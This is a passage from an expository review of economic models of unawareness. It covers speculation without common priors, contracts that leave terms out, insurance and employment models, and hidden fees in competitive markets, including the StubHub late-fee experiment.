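In the share sale, each of the two people is missing something about the payoffs. Galanis shows that unawareness can also lead to speculation when both sides understand the payoffs perfectly and have a common prior. In his example, there are three equally likely states. The first investor wins 1 in states 1 and 3 and loses 1.5 in state 2, and the second investor takes the other side of the bet.

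The first investor is fully aware but has no information about which state holds, so she expects to gain (1 − 1.5 + 1)/3 = 1/6. The second investor's awareness depends on the state. We can suppose there are two topics, X and Y, and he has thought of only X in state 1, both in state 2 and only Y in state 3.

| True state | Topics he has thought of | States he considers possible | What the bet pays him | What he expects |
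|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 1 and 2 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | X and Y | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Y | 2 and 3 | −1 | 0.25 |

In every state he expects to gain, so he always accepts, but he loses 1/6 on average. As the table shows, the proof for fully aware agents fails because the groups of states he considers possible overlap. He therefore counts state 2, the only one in which he wins, three times across his expectations.

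If he could take his own awareness into account, he would refuse the bet in states 1 and 3. In state 1, for example, he could reason that he would have thought of Y if the state were 2, and he has not, so the state must be 1 and he will lose. But he cannot reason this way without thinking of Y. Galanis says that such investors take information at face value and cannot fully understand why others are selling when they are buying.

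Both investors expect to gain in all three states, but this is not common knowledge. In a standard model, anything true in every state is common knowledge, so a common prior rules out such a bet. With unawareness, a person can fail to see that something is true in every state because he can reason only about the states he can describe.

Galanis works out what it takes to rule out speculation in several settings:

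| Setting | What rules it out under unawareness |
|---|---|
| A bet from which it is common knowledge that everyone expects to gain | A common prior |
| A bet from which everyone expects to gain in every state | A common prior, if each investor's beliefs would stay the same on taking account of their own level of awareness |
| Speculation in the equilibrium of a game | A common prior and correct perception of one's own payoffs, with either the condition above or a restriction on how awareness varies between states |
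| Common knowledge that a trade improves on an efficient allocation | Everyone's awareness of all the facts that determine payoffs, itself common knowledge |

The restriction in the third row rules out awareness that varies the way the second investor's does. Galanis gives the example of someone who, in one state, is aware of the theory of relativity and therefore of basic mathematics and basic physics. Under the restriction, she cannot be aware of only the mathematics in another state and only the physics in a third.

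These results are reassuring about many financial bets, whose terms everyone can state, but much less so about the share purchase. Galanis defines his bets on states that all the investors are aware of, and his equilibrium result requires even an unaware investor to be right about what each of her actions will pay. The share buyer does not know that the lawsuit can reduce what she receives, so she is wrong about what buying will pay, and the conditions in the last two rows of the table fail in her case.

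Galanis also assumes, as most of this literature does, that investors never suspect that their models are incomplete. He acknowledges that this is restrictive, since an investor who did suspect it might refuse a trade that her own probabilities favour.

### Unawareness and actual trading

The no-trade theorems are hard to reconcile with how much people trade. Heifetz and colleagues point to the huge daily volume of currency trading, most of which they regard as purely speculative. The need for cash explains some trading, but Galanis reports a consensus that it cannot explain why there is so much.

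Unawareness could help explain the remainder, but the volume of trading is weak evidence for it because other explanations could also account for that volume. Traders may start from different priors. They may also be overconfident, as in a model by Scheinkman and Xiong that Galanis cites, in which each of two groups overestimates one public signal and dismisses the other as noise. Galanis argues that comparing trading environments might separate these explanations, because unawareness permits speculation in some settings but not others. His argument is theoretical and uses no market data.

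The share-sale example also shows that such a trade is possible, but not how often one occurs. A buyer of a whole firm would normally ask about lawsuits, so the example applies to her only if neither she nor her advisers think to ask about the possibility that matters.

### Why coherence rules out a Dutch book but not a loss

A naive agent's coherence does protect it against one kind of exploitation, the Dutch book, which is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose it money in every state it recognises. Suppose an incoherent agent will pay 15 for a ticket worth 100 if the innovation occurs and 95 for a ticket worth 100 if it does not. A bookmaker who sells the agent both tickets collects 110 and pays out 100 whatever happens. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the firm, because the two prices add up to more than 100.

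The share buyer does not make this mistake. She gives the innovation probability 0.1, so she pays at most 10 for one ticket and 90 for the other, and together they return 100. More generally, an agent who values bets at their expected payoff accepts a bet only if that payoff, by her own probabilities, is at least zero. Expected payoffs add up, so any collection of bets she accepts also has an expected payoff of at least zero. A collection that lost money in every state would have a negative expected payoff, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her as long as her model and probabilities stay fixed.

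Suppose her model omits some states but has the right payoffs in the rest. Then even a fully aware opponent cannot make her lose in every state of the full model while her awareness stays the same, because any collection of bets she accepts must at least break even in some state she recognises, and that state also belongs to the full model.

The seller can still make the buyer lose money on average. She thinks she cannot lose by paying 100 for a share, because she believes it will be worth either 100 or 120. In the full model, she gains 20 with probability 0.05, loses 20 with probability 0.45 and otherwise breaks even, for an average loss of 8. The purchase is not a Dutch book in either model.

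An opponent can also profit without taking any risk. The buyer described earlier gives states A and B probability 0.5 each and has never thought of state C, but the true probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The opponent sells her one ticket that pays 100 in A and another that pays 100 in B, at 50 each. She believes that the pair will return what she paid. It does in A or B, but in C she loses 100, so he gains 20 on average and can never lose. This is not quite a Dutch book, because she breaks even in the two states she knows about. To make her lose in every state, he would have to trade with her twice and tell her about a possibility between the two trades.

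## Contracts that leave terms out

The share buyer loses through events that neither side controls, but someone who signs a contract can also lose through what the other party does afterwards. If an employment contract does not cover when the worker is paid or what pension she receives, her employer may be free to decide both as he likes. Since he usually drafts the contract, he also influences which of his choices she thinks about before signing.

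Economists study such arrangements with principal-agent models, in which a principal offers a contract and an agent accepts or rejects it. Chen and Zhao (2013), in *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions*, adapt the standard model to an agent who has not thought of some of the actions open to her or to the principal. They then work out how far she can protect herself by asking why the principal made the offer.

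### Mentioned and unmentioned actions

In the full model, each party has several action sets, one for each matter it decides. An employer's sets might cover pay, housing and pensions, while an employee's might cover effort and training. Before seeing the contract, the agent has only some of these sets in mind, a collection Chen and Zhao call W. The principal has all the sets in mind and knows which ones the agent is missing.

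He then chooses a collection V of the missing sets to mention in the contract. Chen and Zhao assume that she understands whatever she reads, so she now considers all the sets in W and V. The contract specifies one action from each of these sets.

Every remaining set has a default action, which the agent assumes without noticing. An agent who has never thought of training does not train, and one who has never thought that an employer might delay her salary values the job as if he will pay on time. She calculates both parties' payoffs by putting these defaults into the true payoff functions, so her figures are correct as long as the defaults hold.

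The interaction has three steps:

1. The principal offers a contract, and the agent adds whatever it mentions to her model.
2. She accepts if the contract seems to give her at least as much as her outside option, meaning what she would get without it. The principal cannot observe her actions, so the contract can only assign her actions that she would choose anyway.
3. She carries out her part and unknowingly takes her default actions. The principal then does what the contract requires of him and whatever he likes in everything it leaves out.

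He has this freedom in the last step because Chen and Zhao assume a court that enforces the written terms and adds none of its own. A court that filled the gaps with terms from ordinary practice would give him less freedom.

### A job offer with a hidden choice

In Chen and Zhao's example, a university is recruiting an experienced assistant professor. The standard contract is a tenure-track post, for which the university must provide campus housing. The university could also offer a specially arranged post as an untenured associate professor, with or without housing. The professor has not thought of this second post, or that the university might withhold housing.

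Let a be 1 if she takes the new post and 0 if she takes the standard one. Let h be 2 if the employer withholds housing and 0 if he provides it. The payoffs are

employer's payoff = 1 − a + a × h

employee's payoff = 1 + a − a × h.

| Outcome | Employer | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Standard post | 1 | 1 |
| New post with housing | 0 | 2 |
| New post without housing | 2 | 0 |
| No agreement | δ, which is below 0 | 1 |

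Chen and Zhao compare four solution concepts, which are rules for predicting what the two parties will do. In the subgame-perfect solution, the employee adds whatever the contract mentions to her model and otherwise takes the offer at face value. If the employer mentions nothing new, she takes the standard post and both get 1. If he mentions the new post but not his choice about housing, she expects 2 and accepts. He then withholds the housing, so he gets 2 and she gets 0. If he mentions both, she will take the new post only with guaranteed housing, which would give him 0, so the most he can get is 1, from the standard post. He therefore mentions the new post but not his choice about housing.

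The employee would have been better off hearing about neither the new post nor the housing choice. Her original model also omitted the housing choice, but the omission did her no harm because the employer could not withhold housing from the standard post. By telling her about the new post, he gives her an option that she values at 2 but that is worth 0.

### Asking why the employer made the offer

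In the justifiable solution, a more suspicious employee compares the employer's offer with every contract he could have offered using only the possibilities she now knows about. She accepts only if, by her own calculations, none of the others would have been better for him. This is similar to forward induction in game theory, in which a player treats someone's earlier move as deliberate and works out what would make it sensible.

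She calculates that the employer would get 0 from the new post with housing and 1 from the standard post. The offer seems too good to be true, so she rejects it. He foresees this and offers the standard contract, which gives each of them 1. She avoids the trap even though she never thinks of the housing choice.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a naive agent cannot suspect her own model. Chen and Zhao acknowledge that only a sophisticated agent can use the test, because it requires her to be aware that something may be wrong. Her evidence also comes from someone else's behaviour, not from her own model, which still looks complete.

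Whether she should refuse depends on the payoff she thinks she would get from a trap. Chen and Zhao set this payoff at the lowest one she could receive from any combination of actions in the full model, which is 0 in the example. They argue that limited liability explains how she can know this figure without knowing the actions that lead to it. An investor may know that she cannot lose more than her stake, even if she cannot imagine how she would lose it. They add that the exact figure does not matter here, since she will refuse if the payoff she fears is anywhere below her outside option.

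They also consider having her fear only the worst outcome she is aware of, but object that someone who has just concluded that her model is incomplete should not rely on it to identify the worst case. In the housing example, this alternative would leave her unprotected, because the worst payoff she can derive from her own model is 1, the same as her outside option, so she would have no reason to refuse.

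### Trap or mistake

An odd offer may also be a mistake. In the trap-filtered solution, an employee who receives an offer that fails the test gives probability ρ (rho) to its being a trap and 1 − ρ to its being an error by the employer. Write u for what the contract seems to be worth to her, Z for the payoff she fears in a trap and r for her outside option. She accepts if

ρ × Z + (1 − ρ) × u ≥ r,

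which rearranges to

ρ ≤ (u − r) / (u − Z).

In the example, u is 2, r is 1 and Z is 0, so she accepts the new post if ρ is at most 1/2. When ρ is 0, she behaves like the employee who takes every offer at face value. When ρ is 1, she accepts only justifiable contracts.

This defence is weaker against offers that look more generous, because they raise the threshold in the formula. If the new post seemed to be worth 4, she would accept it with ρ as high as 3/4. An employer can exploit this whenever the extra value depends on something the contract does not guarantee. A real employee might be more suspicious of more generous offers, but in the model ρ is the same for all odd offers.

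Chen and Zhao explain ρ by supposing that the worker is initially certain that she knows the whole game and that the employer is competent. An odd offer forces her to give up one of these beliefs, and ρ is the probability she then assigns to her model being incomplete. An ordinary-looking offer is consistent with both beliefs, so she suspects nothing.

The model does not require ρ to match the true frequency of traps. Chen and Zhao remark that people are more willing to accept odd offers in a society where traps are uncommon. But an employer gains most by setting traps where people least expect them, so a low ρ may not stay accurate for long.

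### Thinking before signing

The last of the four solutions lets the employee investigate an odd offer before deciding. She chooses a probability c of discovering the trap if there is one, and pays a cost that rises with c. In the example, the cost is c²/2. If she finds a trap, she refuses and gets 1. If she finds nothing, she accepts. Her expected payoff at the start is therefore

ρ × c × 1 + ρ × (1 − c) × 0 + (1 − ρ) × 2 − c²/2.

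This is highest when c = ρ, so she investigates more carefully when she thinks a trap is more likely. Substituting c = ρ gives 2 − 2ρ + ρ²/2, which is at least 1 if ρ is at most 2 − √2, or about 0.586. She can consider offers she would previously have refused, because she has some chance of withdrawing in time.

The employer, however, now risks ending up with no agreement. If she discovers the trap he gets δ, so setting one is worthwhile only if

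2 × (1 − ρ) + δ × ρ ≥ 1, or ρ ≤ 1 / (2 − δ).

Since δ is negative, this limit is always below 1/2. For example, if δ is −1, he sets a trap only when ρ is at most 1/3. The employee's ability to think therefore makes her more willing to consider odd offers but him less willing to set traps.

The table compares the four solutions when δ is −1. The payoffs are the true ones, including the cost of thinking.

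| How the employee treats the offer | When the employer sets the trap | Employer's payoff with the trap | Employee's payoff with the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it at face value | Always | 2 | 0 |
| Accepts only justifiable contracts | Never | – | – |
| Weighs trap against mistake | ρ ≤ 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighs them and investigates | ρ ≤ 1/3 | 2 − 3ρ | ρ − ρ²/2 |

Where there is no trap, both get 1. An employee who thinks but has a low ρ is still exposed. At ρ = 0.2, she misses four out of five traps and gets 0.18 on average. Chen and Zhao prove that, in general, the principal does best against an agent who takes offers at face value and worst against one who insists on justifiability, with the other two cases in between.

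Jean Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009) also assumes that thinking takes effort. As Chen and Zhao describe it, the game and the parties' rationality are common knowledge in Tirole's model, so every contract the parties sign is justifiable. His agent thinks before signing whenever the principal has not made her aware of the alternatives, even if the offer looks reasonable, whereas Chen and Zhao's agent never investigates an ordinary-looking contract. Tirole's agent may therefore spend effort looking for a problem that does not exist.

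### Traps that pass the test

The employee can apply the justifiability test only if she knows what different contracts are worth to the employer. In the housing example, she knows that the new post with housing would leave him 1 worse off than the standard post. If she mistakenly believed that the new post also saved him at least 1 in some other way, his offer would look sensible and she would accept it. The share buyer made a similar error when she explained why the owner was willing to sell without thinking of the lawsuit.

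She also has to list every contract he could have offered and predict how she would have responded to each. Chen and Zhao assume that this takes her no effort. They note that if it took effort, she would also face the problem of whether it is worth thinking about whether to think.

Even an employee who does all this correctly can miss a trap. Chen and Zhao point out that if the employer could secretly withhold housing from the standard post as well, any contract could contain a trap. Suppose this would transfer 1 from her to him. He would offer the standard contract, which she expects to give each of them 1, and then withhold the housing, leaving him with 2 and her with 0. Her value of ρ makes no difference, because the offer is exactly what she expects.

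The test works in the original example because the employer has to offer something unusual before he can exploit her. If he can profit by leaving a term out of an ordinary contract, she sees nothing suspicious. Insurance is a natural place to look for such cases, because insurers usually draft the policies and know more than their customers about what can go wrong.

### Insurance against losses the buyer has not imagined

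In *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*, Filiz-Ozbay (2011) studies an insurer who has thought of more kinds of damage than his customer has. In one example, the customer owns something worth 1,000 that will suffer damage of either 100, with probability 0.99, or 900, with probability 0.01. She has thought only of the damage of 100, so she expects to lose exactly that. Her utility is the square root of the money she ends up with, so she is risk averse and would pay more than her average loss to avoid uncertainty.

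If the insurer does not mention the larger loss, he can charge her 100 for a policy that covers only the smaller one. He pays out 99 on average and keeps 1. One time in a hundred, she pays the premium, suffers the uncovered loss of 900 and has nothing left.

He may be able to make much more by mentioning the larger loss. The customer then has to decide how likely it is, and she has no reason to trust a figure from someone who profits from her fear. Filiz-Ozbay at first requires only that the customer's new beliefs keep the relative odds of the damages she already knew about, give every damage some probability, and allow the insurer at least to break even where possible. Suppose she decides that the loss of 900 has probability 0.99. She will then pay 895.96 for full cover, which costs the insurer only 108 on average, so he gains 787.96.

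Filiz-Ozbay rules out this outcome with a test like Chen and Zhao's. The customer uses her own probabilities to check whether the insurer would have gained more by telling her less. She calculates that he gains 895.96 − 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 900 = 3.96 from the policy he is offering. If he had not mentioned the larger loss, he would have collected 100 and almost never paid out, for a gain of 99. So her belief that the larger loss is nearly certain cannot explain why he told her about it.

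The test limits how likely the insurer can make the loss seem, but he can still overcharge her heavily. Suppose she gives the loss of 900 a probability of 0.5. She will then pay 600 for full cover. By her calculations, he gains 100 from this policy and would have gained only 50 by not mentioning the loss, so his offer makes sense to her. The cover actually costs him only 108 on average. In this example, his offer would make sense to her at any probability up to 0.75, although the true probability is 0.01.

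The test does not protect the customer from the policy that leaves out the larger loss, because she would have to think of that loss herself to fault the insurer for not mentioning it. Filiz-Ozbay calls an equilibrium consistent if it passes the test, and proves that one always exists in which the contract mentions nothing new.

In some cases, only incomplete contracts can pass the test. In another of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, an object worth 10 will suffer damage of either 8.79, with probability 0.01, or 9, with probability 0.99. The customer has thought only of 8.79. She will buy a policy that covers both losses only if she thinks 9 is likely enough to justify the price. But she can understand why the insurer mentioned 9 only if she thinks it is unlikely, because otherwise he would have earned more by leaving it out. No probability meets both conditions, so every policy that passes omits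 a loss that occurs 99 times in 100.

Extreme caution about probabilities does not solve the problem either. Filiz-Ozbay considers a customer who judges each policy by the worst beliefs that fit it. A single insurer facing such a customer mentions either nothing new or just one costly damage. If that damage is unlikely, the insurer profits because the customer overestimates its probability and pays too much for the cover.

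### Competing insurers

Competition gives insurers a reason to tell the customer more. Suppose several insurers know about the loss of 900 and none mentions it. They compete until the policy covering the loss of 100 costs 99, which leaves them no profit. One of them can now make a profit by mentioning the larger loss and offering to cover it, because the customer will want that cover and the other insurers' policies will look inadequate.

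Filiz-Ozbay proves that when insurers compete, there is always an equilibrium in which every insurer mentions every damage, covers it fully and charges the average cost, which is 108 in the first example. Filiz-Ozbay also shows that the customer learns of at least one new damage in every equilibrium where all insurers make the same offer, if some damage she has not thought of would leave her no better off than she expects to be without insurance. The loss of 900 easily meets this condition.

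These results do not guarantee that she learns everything. In some situations, competing insurers still offer incomplete policies, and the condition under which she learns something may fail if all the damages she has overlooked are small. The model also assumes that every insurer knows the full list of damages, and competition cannot reveal a loss that none of them has thought of.

### Hiding a risk from a manager

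When an employer cannot observe how hard someone works, a problem economists call moral hazard, the employer often ties pay to results. In *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*, Auster (2012) works out which risks such an employer will mention. In her example, a firm's owner hires a manager who has never considered that a product might harm consumers and lead to a recall. A recall is less likely if the manager works hard.

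If the owner does not mention a recall, he can write a contract that pays her the minimum, zero in the model, whenever something unexpected happens. She ignores this possibility when deciding whether to take the job, so he can hire her for less on average. If he does mention a recall, he loses this saving but can use recalls as evidence of whether she worked hard. Motivating her then costs less, because he no longer has to rely as much on less informative results.

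Suppose the owner expects to pay her 120 if no recall occurs, but could hire her for 100 if he could observe her effort. The extra 20 is the cost of motivating her through risky pay. Suppose also that mentioning a recall and tying her pay to it would reduce the expected payment to 110.

| Probability of a recall if she works hard | Expected payment if he does not mention it | Expected payment if he mentions it | Cheaper choice |
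|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 × 120 = 114 | 110 | Mention it |
| 0.10 | 0.90 × 120 = 108 | 110 | Leave it out |

Auster concludes that the owner will mention risks that are unlikely but reveal a lot about effort. In this illustration, mentioning a risk could save the owner at most 20, because he has to pay at least 100 even with perfect information. Leaving out a risk with a probability above 1/6 saves him more than 20, so he leaves out all such risks. These likelier risks also reduce the manager's expected pay the most.

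Auster also asks whether the manager should find the contract suspicious, and proves that the owner's best contract is justifiable if, by the manager's calculations, the owner can expect not to lose money and it is worth his while to have her work hard. The owner makes the best possible use of the results the manager knows about, so the contract looks to her exactly like one from an owner who has told her everything.

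The test might expose the owner if the possibility he left unmentioned were a very good one. If the firm is profitable only because of a potential success that she has never considered, she would calculate that he loses money by hiring her and wonder why he wants to. But an owner who hides only bad outcomes makes the firm look more profitable than it is, so his wish to hire her seems natural.

Competition among owners also helps the manager, but her suspicion can reduce its effect. When several fully aware owners compete for a manager who does not test their contracts, they tell her everything in the only equilibrium where they all make the same offer. If she insists on justifiable contracts, that equilibrium still exists, but Auster's proof that it is the only one with identical offers requires enough owners to be competing.

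### When leaving a term out does no harm

An employer can also benefit from an employee's unawareness without making her worse off. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) considers an employee who has never realised that she could vary her effort. She might keep her tools in good condition because her parents brought her up to do so. If the employer wrote this into her contract, she would realise that she could do less. He would then have to tie her pay to results and compensate her for the risk. If he leaves it out, he can pay her a fixed wage.

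The employer's profit from leaving effort out of the contract is highest when the worker's habitual effort equals the level he would choose if he could observe it, and falls as her habitual effort moves above or below that level. He therefore tells her that she can choose her effort only if she habitually does far too little or far too much. In von Thadden and Zhao's numerical example, a project succeeds with probability a/(1 + a), where a is effort. The employer leaves effort out of the contract if her habitual effort is between 0.18 and 0.64. If he told her about the choice and motivated her in the cheapest way, she would choose 0.23.

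Von Thadden and Zhao state that there is no exploitation in their model. The employee does not realise she could choose her effort, but she correctly judges her pay and how tiring the work will be. Auster's manager, by contrast, overestimates her pay. Von Thadden and Zhao conclude that when all employees are unaware, a public campaign to inform them would not increase welfare, because it would force the employer to use costly incentives. This conclusion assumes that the employer knows all the relevant choices and that learning about them would not help employees find better jobs elsewhere.

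Some employees may already know that they can vary their effort. They will accept the fixed wage and do as little as possible, and the employer cannot tell them apart from the others. If few employees know this, he tolerates the cost and leaves effort out of the contract, so the others stay unaware. If many do, he may earn more by explaining the choice to everyone and using incentive pay.

In this mixed workforce, suspicion does encourage disclosure. The employer would like to offer different contracts to the two groups, but an unaware employee cannot see why he would offer more than one. If she accepts only contracts that make sense to her, he has to choose between offering a single fixed wage and making everyone aware, which reduces his profit from keeping her unaware.

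Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, find a similar pattern when an investor may delegate a decision to a financial expert. The expert reveals every possibility to an investor who already knows of many, but reveals only some or none to an investor who knows of few.

More disclosure can also reduce efficiency. Ostrizek (2014), in *Essays on contract theory with unawareness*, finds that competition between employers can be inefficient because it leads them to inform productive unaware employees too often. In Filiz-Ozbay's insurance market, by contrast, the customer needs to know about the omitted loss to insure against it.

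The less aware party may also write the contract. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2020) study a buyer who has not thought of some events that affect her supplier's costs. Only some suppliers gain by telling her about these events before she draws up her contracts. When a supplier tells her about one, she learns that it is possible and also learns something about what kind of supplier he is.

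### The cost of refusing good offers

An employee who refuses every odd offer avoids traps but also turns down generous mistakes. In Chen and Zhao's example, an employer who offers the new post by mistake and does provide housing gives her 2 instead of 1. Let t be the true share of traps among the odd offers she receives. Accepting them all gives her 2 × (1 − t) on average, while refusing them gives her 1, so refusing is better only if t is above 1/2. If one odd offer in five is a trap, she gives up an average of 0.6 on each offer she refuses.

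She may also refuse an offer that is good for both sides. Suppose an outside grant she has never heard of gives the employer an extra 2 for filling the new post, and he intends to provide the housing. Each would get 2. But she calculates that he would get 0, so she suspects a trap and refuses.

An honest employer can often solve this problem by telling the employee about the grant, which makes his offer justifiable. Chen and Zhao prove that the principal can always offer at least one justifiable contract, because he can make the agent fully aware. But an employer may not realise that the employee is suspicious, or he may have reasons to keep the grant confidential. She also has to believe him. In the model, the agent understands and accepts whatever the contract mentions, but a real employee might suspect that the employer had invented the grant to make a trap look reasonable.

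These models do not measure how often people make either kind of mistake. Chen and Zhao cite experiments in which people make errors even when they know which option is better. This supports treating some odd offers as mistakes, but it does not show what value of ρ people use when they read a contract. Andreas Blume and Uri Gneezy's *Cognitive Forward Induction and Coordination without Common Knowledge* (2009) studies a related kind of reasoning experimentally, but in coordination rather than contracts.

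A direct test would give people a series of contracts, some of which leave out a harmful term, and vary the share of unusually generous contracts that do so. If Chen and Zhao are right, people should refuse more of the generous contracts as that share rises, but continue to accept harmful contracts that look ordinary.

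## Hidden charges and the limits of competition

Competing insurers in Filiz-Ozbay's model gain by telling a customer about a loss she has overlooked, because she then wants to insure against it. Hotels gain much less by telling guests about a parking charge. A guest who knows about the charge can park elsewhere, which makes her less profitable to any hotel that relies on it. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) show in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* that competition in such a market can leave naive buyers uninformed even when informing them would cost nothing.

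### A room with a hidden charge

A shrouded attribute is a product feature that the seller hides even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. Gabaix and Laibson focus on add-ons, extras that a buyer can avoid with some effort. A hotel guest can use her own phone, for example, or eat at a restaurant instead of ordering room service.

Suppose a room costs a hotel 100 to supply and an add-on costs it nothing. The hotel can charge up to 20 for the add-on before guests refuse to pay. A guest who thinks of the add-on when she books can arrange to do without it, but this takes effort that she would pay 5 to avoid. Half the guests are informed and do this. The other half are naive and compare hotels by room price alone. By the time they discover the add-on, it is too late to avoid it with so little effort.

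Every hotel charges 20 for the add-on, because only naive guests buy it and they did not consider it when choosing where to stay. The add-on brings in an average of 10 per guest. Hotels compete for that money by cutting the room price to 90, where revenue just covers cost.

| Guest | Room | Add-on | Effort | Total cost to the guest | Hotel's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 90 | 20 | 0 | 110 | 10 |
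| Informed | 90 | 0 | 5 | 95 | −10 |

Competition has removed the hotels' profits, but naive guests still pay 15 more than informed ones, and their money funds a discount on everyone's room.

Suppose a rival advertises the truth about the add-on, includes it free and asks 100 for the room. Any guest who understands the advertisement becomes informed and compares the rival's 100 with the 95 it would cost her to stay at the old hotel and avoid the add-on. She stays at the old hotel, so the rival gains no guests. To match 95, it would have to lose 5 on every guest. Informing a naive guest saves her money and costs her hotel money but earns nothing for the firm that informs her, which Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing.

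The old hotel would earn more without its informed guests, since it loses 10 on each of them. But it cannot tell them apart from naive guests when they book, and a higher room price would drive away naive guests too.

### When concealment persists

Write α for the share of naive guests, p for the highest price the hotel can charge for the add-on, and e for the cost of avoiding it. Competition sets the room price at 100 − αp, so an informed guest pays 100 − αp + e. She prefers this to an honest rival's price of 100 if αp is greater than e, that is, if

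α > e / p.

Above this threshold, an equilibrium exists in which every hotel conceals the add-on. In the example, the threshold is 5/20, or one guest in four.

If only one guest in five were naive, the room price would fall only to 96. An informed guest would pay at most 5 to save herself the effort of avoiding the add-on. For her, the room and that effort together would be equivalent to paying 101, so she would move to an honest rival charging 100. In the equilibrium that Gabaix and Laibson find for this case, hotels advertise the add-on at 5 and charge 95 for the room, so everyone pays 100.

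Above the threshold, the same market can have an equilibrium with open prices as well as one with hidden prices. If the other hotels already advertise the add-on and enough naive guests notice, too few guests remain uninformed for a hotel to gain by concealing its own.

While hotels conceal the add-on, each guest who learns about it raises what the remaining naive guests pay. If the naive share falls from 50 to 40 per cent, the room price rises to 92 and naive guests pay 112 in total. Waste also rises, because more guests spend 5 to avoid an add-on that costs nothing to supply.

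Gabaix and Laibson also consider customers who learn from experience, such as bank customers who repeatedly face the same fee. Suppose everyone faces the fee ten times, and naive customers pay it four times before they start avoiding it. With the numbers from the hotel example, the share of naive customers needed to guarantee an equilibrium with concealment rises from 1/4 to 5/8. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they have held an account. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and banks can introduce new fees.

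The argument depends on some customers not thinking about the add-on at all. A guest who knew that hotels charge for extras, but could not find the price, would assume it was high, so the hotel would gain nothing by hiding it.

The model's results depend little on why naive buyers ignore the add-on. In one variant, all prices are on display but naive buyers never think of the add-on, which is unawareness in the sense used here. Gabaix and Laibson report nearly the same results for this variant. They report no change when naive buyers know about the add-on but underestimate how much they will use it. Hidden charges in a competitive market are therefore weak evidence that buyers are unaware of them.

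### When deception stays profitable

The hotels end up with no profit because they can cut their room prices as far as they like. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, study markets in which something stops the advertised price from falling that far. They argue that American law prevents mutual funds from offering new investors a discount, so a fund's entry fee cannot go below zero. A credit card company has reason not to pay people to sign up, because many would take the money and use another card.

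In their basic model, buyers cannot avoid the hidden charge. A firm that conceals it shares the buyers with its competitors. A firm that reveals everyone's charges can win the whole market, but then it can ask no more than the product is worth. Concealment survives if, for every firm,

market share × (advertised price + hidden charge − cost) ≥ value to the buyer − cost.

Suppose a service costs 100 to supply, the advertised price cannot go below 95, and the hidden charge is 20. At an advertised price of 95, each sale makes a profit of 15.

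| Value to the buyer | Number of equal firms | A firm's profit per buyer in the market if it conceals | If it reveals | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 2 | 7.5 | 6 | Both conceal |
| 106 | 3 | 5 | 6 | The charge comes out |
| 98 | 3 | 5 | −2 | All conceal |
| 98 | 30 | 0.5 | −2 | All conceal |

When the service is worth more than it costs, a third competitor is enough to protect buyers. Once the charge is public, competition lowers the total price from 115 to 100. When the service is worth less than it costs, no number of competitors protects buyers, because no firm can profitably sell it to someone who knows the full price. Buyers then pay 115 for a service worth 98 to them, and new firms have a reason to hide the charge too.

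Informed buyers help only in the first case, where the service is worth 106. If half the buyers know about the charge, those buyers refuse to pay 115, so each of two concealing firms earns 3.75 per buyer in the market instead of 7.5, and revealing the charge becomes more profitable. If the service is worth only 98, informed buyers don't buy it, and the firms keep selling to the naive ones.

A better product can make matters worse by removing firms' reason to reveal a hidden charge. Suppose the three firms selling the service worth 106 also sell an openly priced alternative, which costs 100 to supply and is worth 110. Competition holds its price at 100, so informed buyers choose it and gain 10. Naive buyers think they can gain 11 from the first service, which they value at 106 and expect to get for 95. A firm that revealed the hidden charge would send them all to the alternative, on which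 it earns nothing. All three firms therefore keep the charge hidden, although one of them would have revealed it if the alternative did not exist.

Heidhues and colleagues apply this to mutual funds. Many researchers believe that actively managed funds usually leave investors worse off after fees than cheap funds that track an index. Even so, the number of active funds in the United States grew from 426 in 1975 to 7,223 in 2012. The model explains this growth if investors overlook management fees. Heidhues and colleagues also treat the lack of efforts to educate investors as evidence that active funds are inferior, since a small fund with a superior product would gain by explaining its fees. That inference depends on the model being right, and they acknowledge that some economists think active managers earn their fees.

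Competition does more to inform buyers when they have overlooked something they would like. Hearing about an extra that is worth at least its price to them does not put them off the product. A firm can reveal the extra, undercut its competitors and win the market, so in the model a firm always reveals it. As in the insurance case, firms have a reason to tell a buyer what she has overlooked if she will then want to buy more from them, but usually not if she will want to buy less.

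### Field evidence on late and hidden fees

These models show what firms would do if enough buyers ignored a charge, but we need experiments to find out whether buyers do. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment that StubHub, a website for reselling event tickets, ran on several million users in August 2015. Until then, StubHub had included all fees in the prices it first showed. It randomly assigned half its visitors in the United States to a version that listed tickets without fees and added the fees at checkout. The fee was about 15 per cent of the ticket price, plus any delivery cost, so a ticket listed at $100 came to about $115 before delivery.

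People who saw the fees late were 14 per cent more likely to buy and spent about 21 per cent more overall, so their average purchase was about 6 per cent more expensive. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28 per cent of the extra revenue to people choosing more expensive tickets, which were generally for better seats. After the experiment, StubHub moved the whole site to late fees, and sellers responded by listing better seats.

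The checkout page showed the fee, so everyone in the experiment was aware of it when they paid, but some may have been unaware of it while they were choosing a ticket. Users who saw the fee late were more likely to leave at checkout and more likely to go back to look at other tickets, so the final price surprised some of them. Others saw the full price and still bought tickets they would not have chosen had they seen it at the start. Blake and colleagues suggest that these buyers may have been reluctant to give up a ticket they had already picked, or unwilling to search again.

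Showing fees late in the purchase also affected experienced users, though less strongly, and the effect persisted beyond a user's first purchase. Someone who has paid the fee before knows that it exists. An earlier StubHub experiment, in 2012, had similar results, even though showing fees late was then the company's normal practice and regular customers had had every chance to learn about them. These results suggest inattention, or the effort of repeatedly adding 15 per cent to listed prices, more than unawareness.

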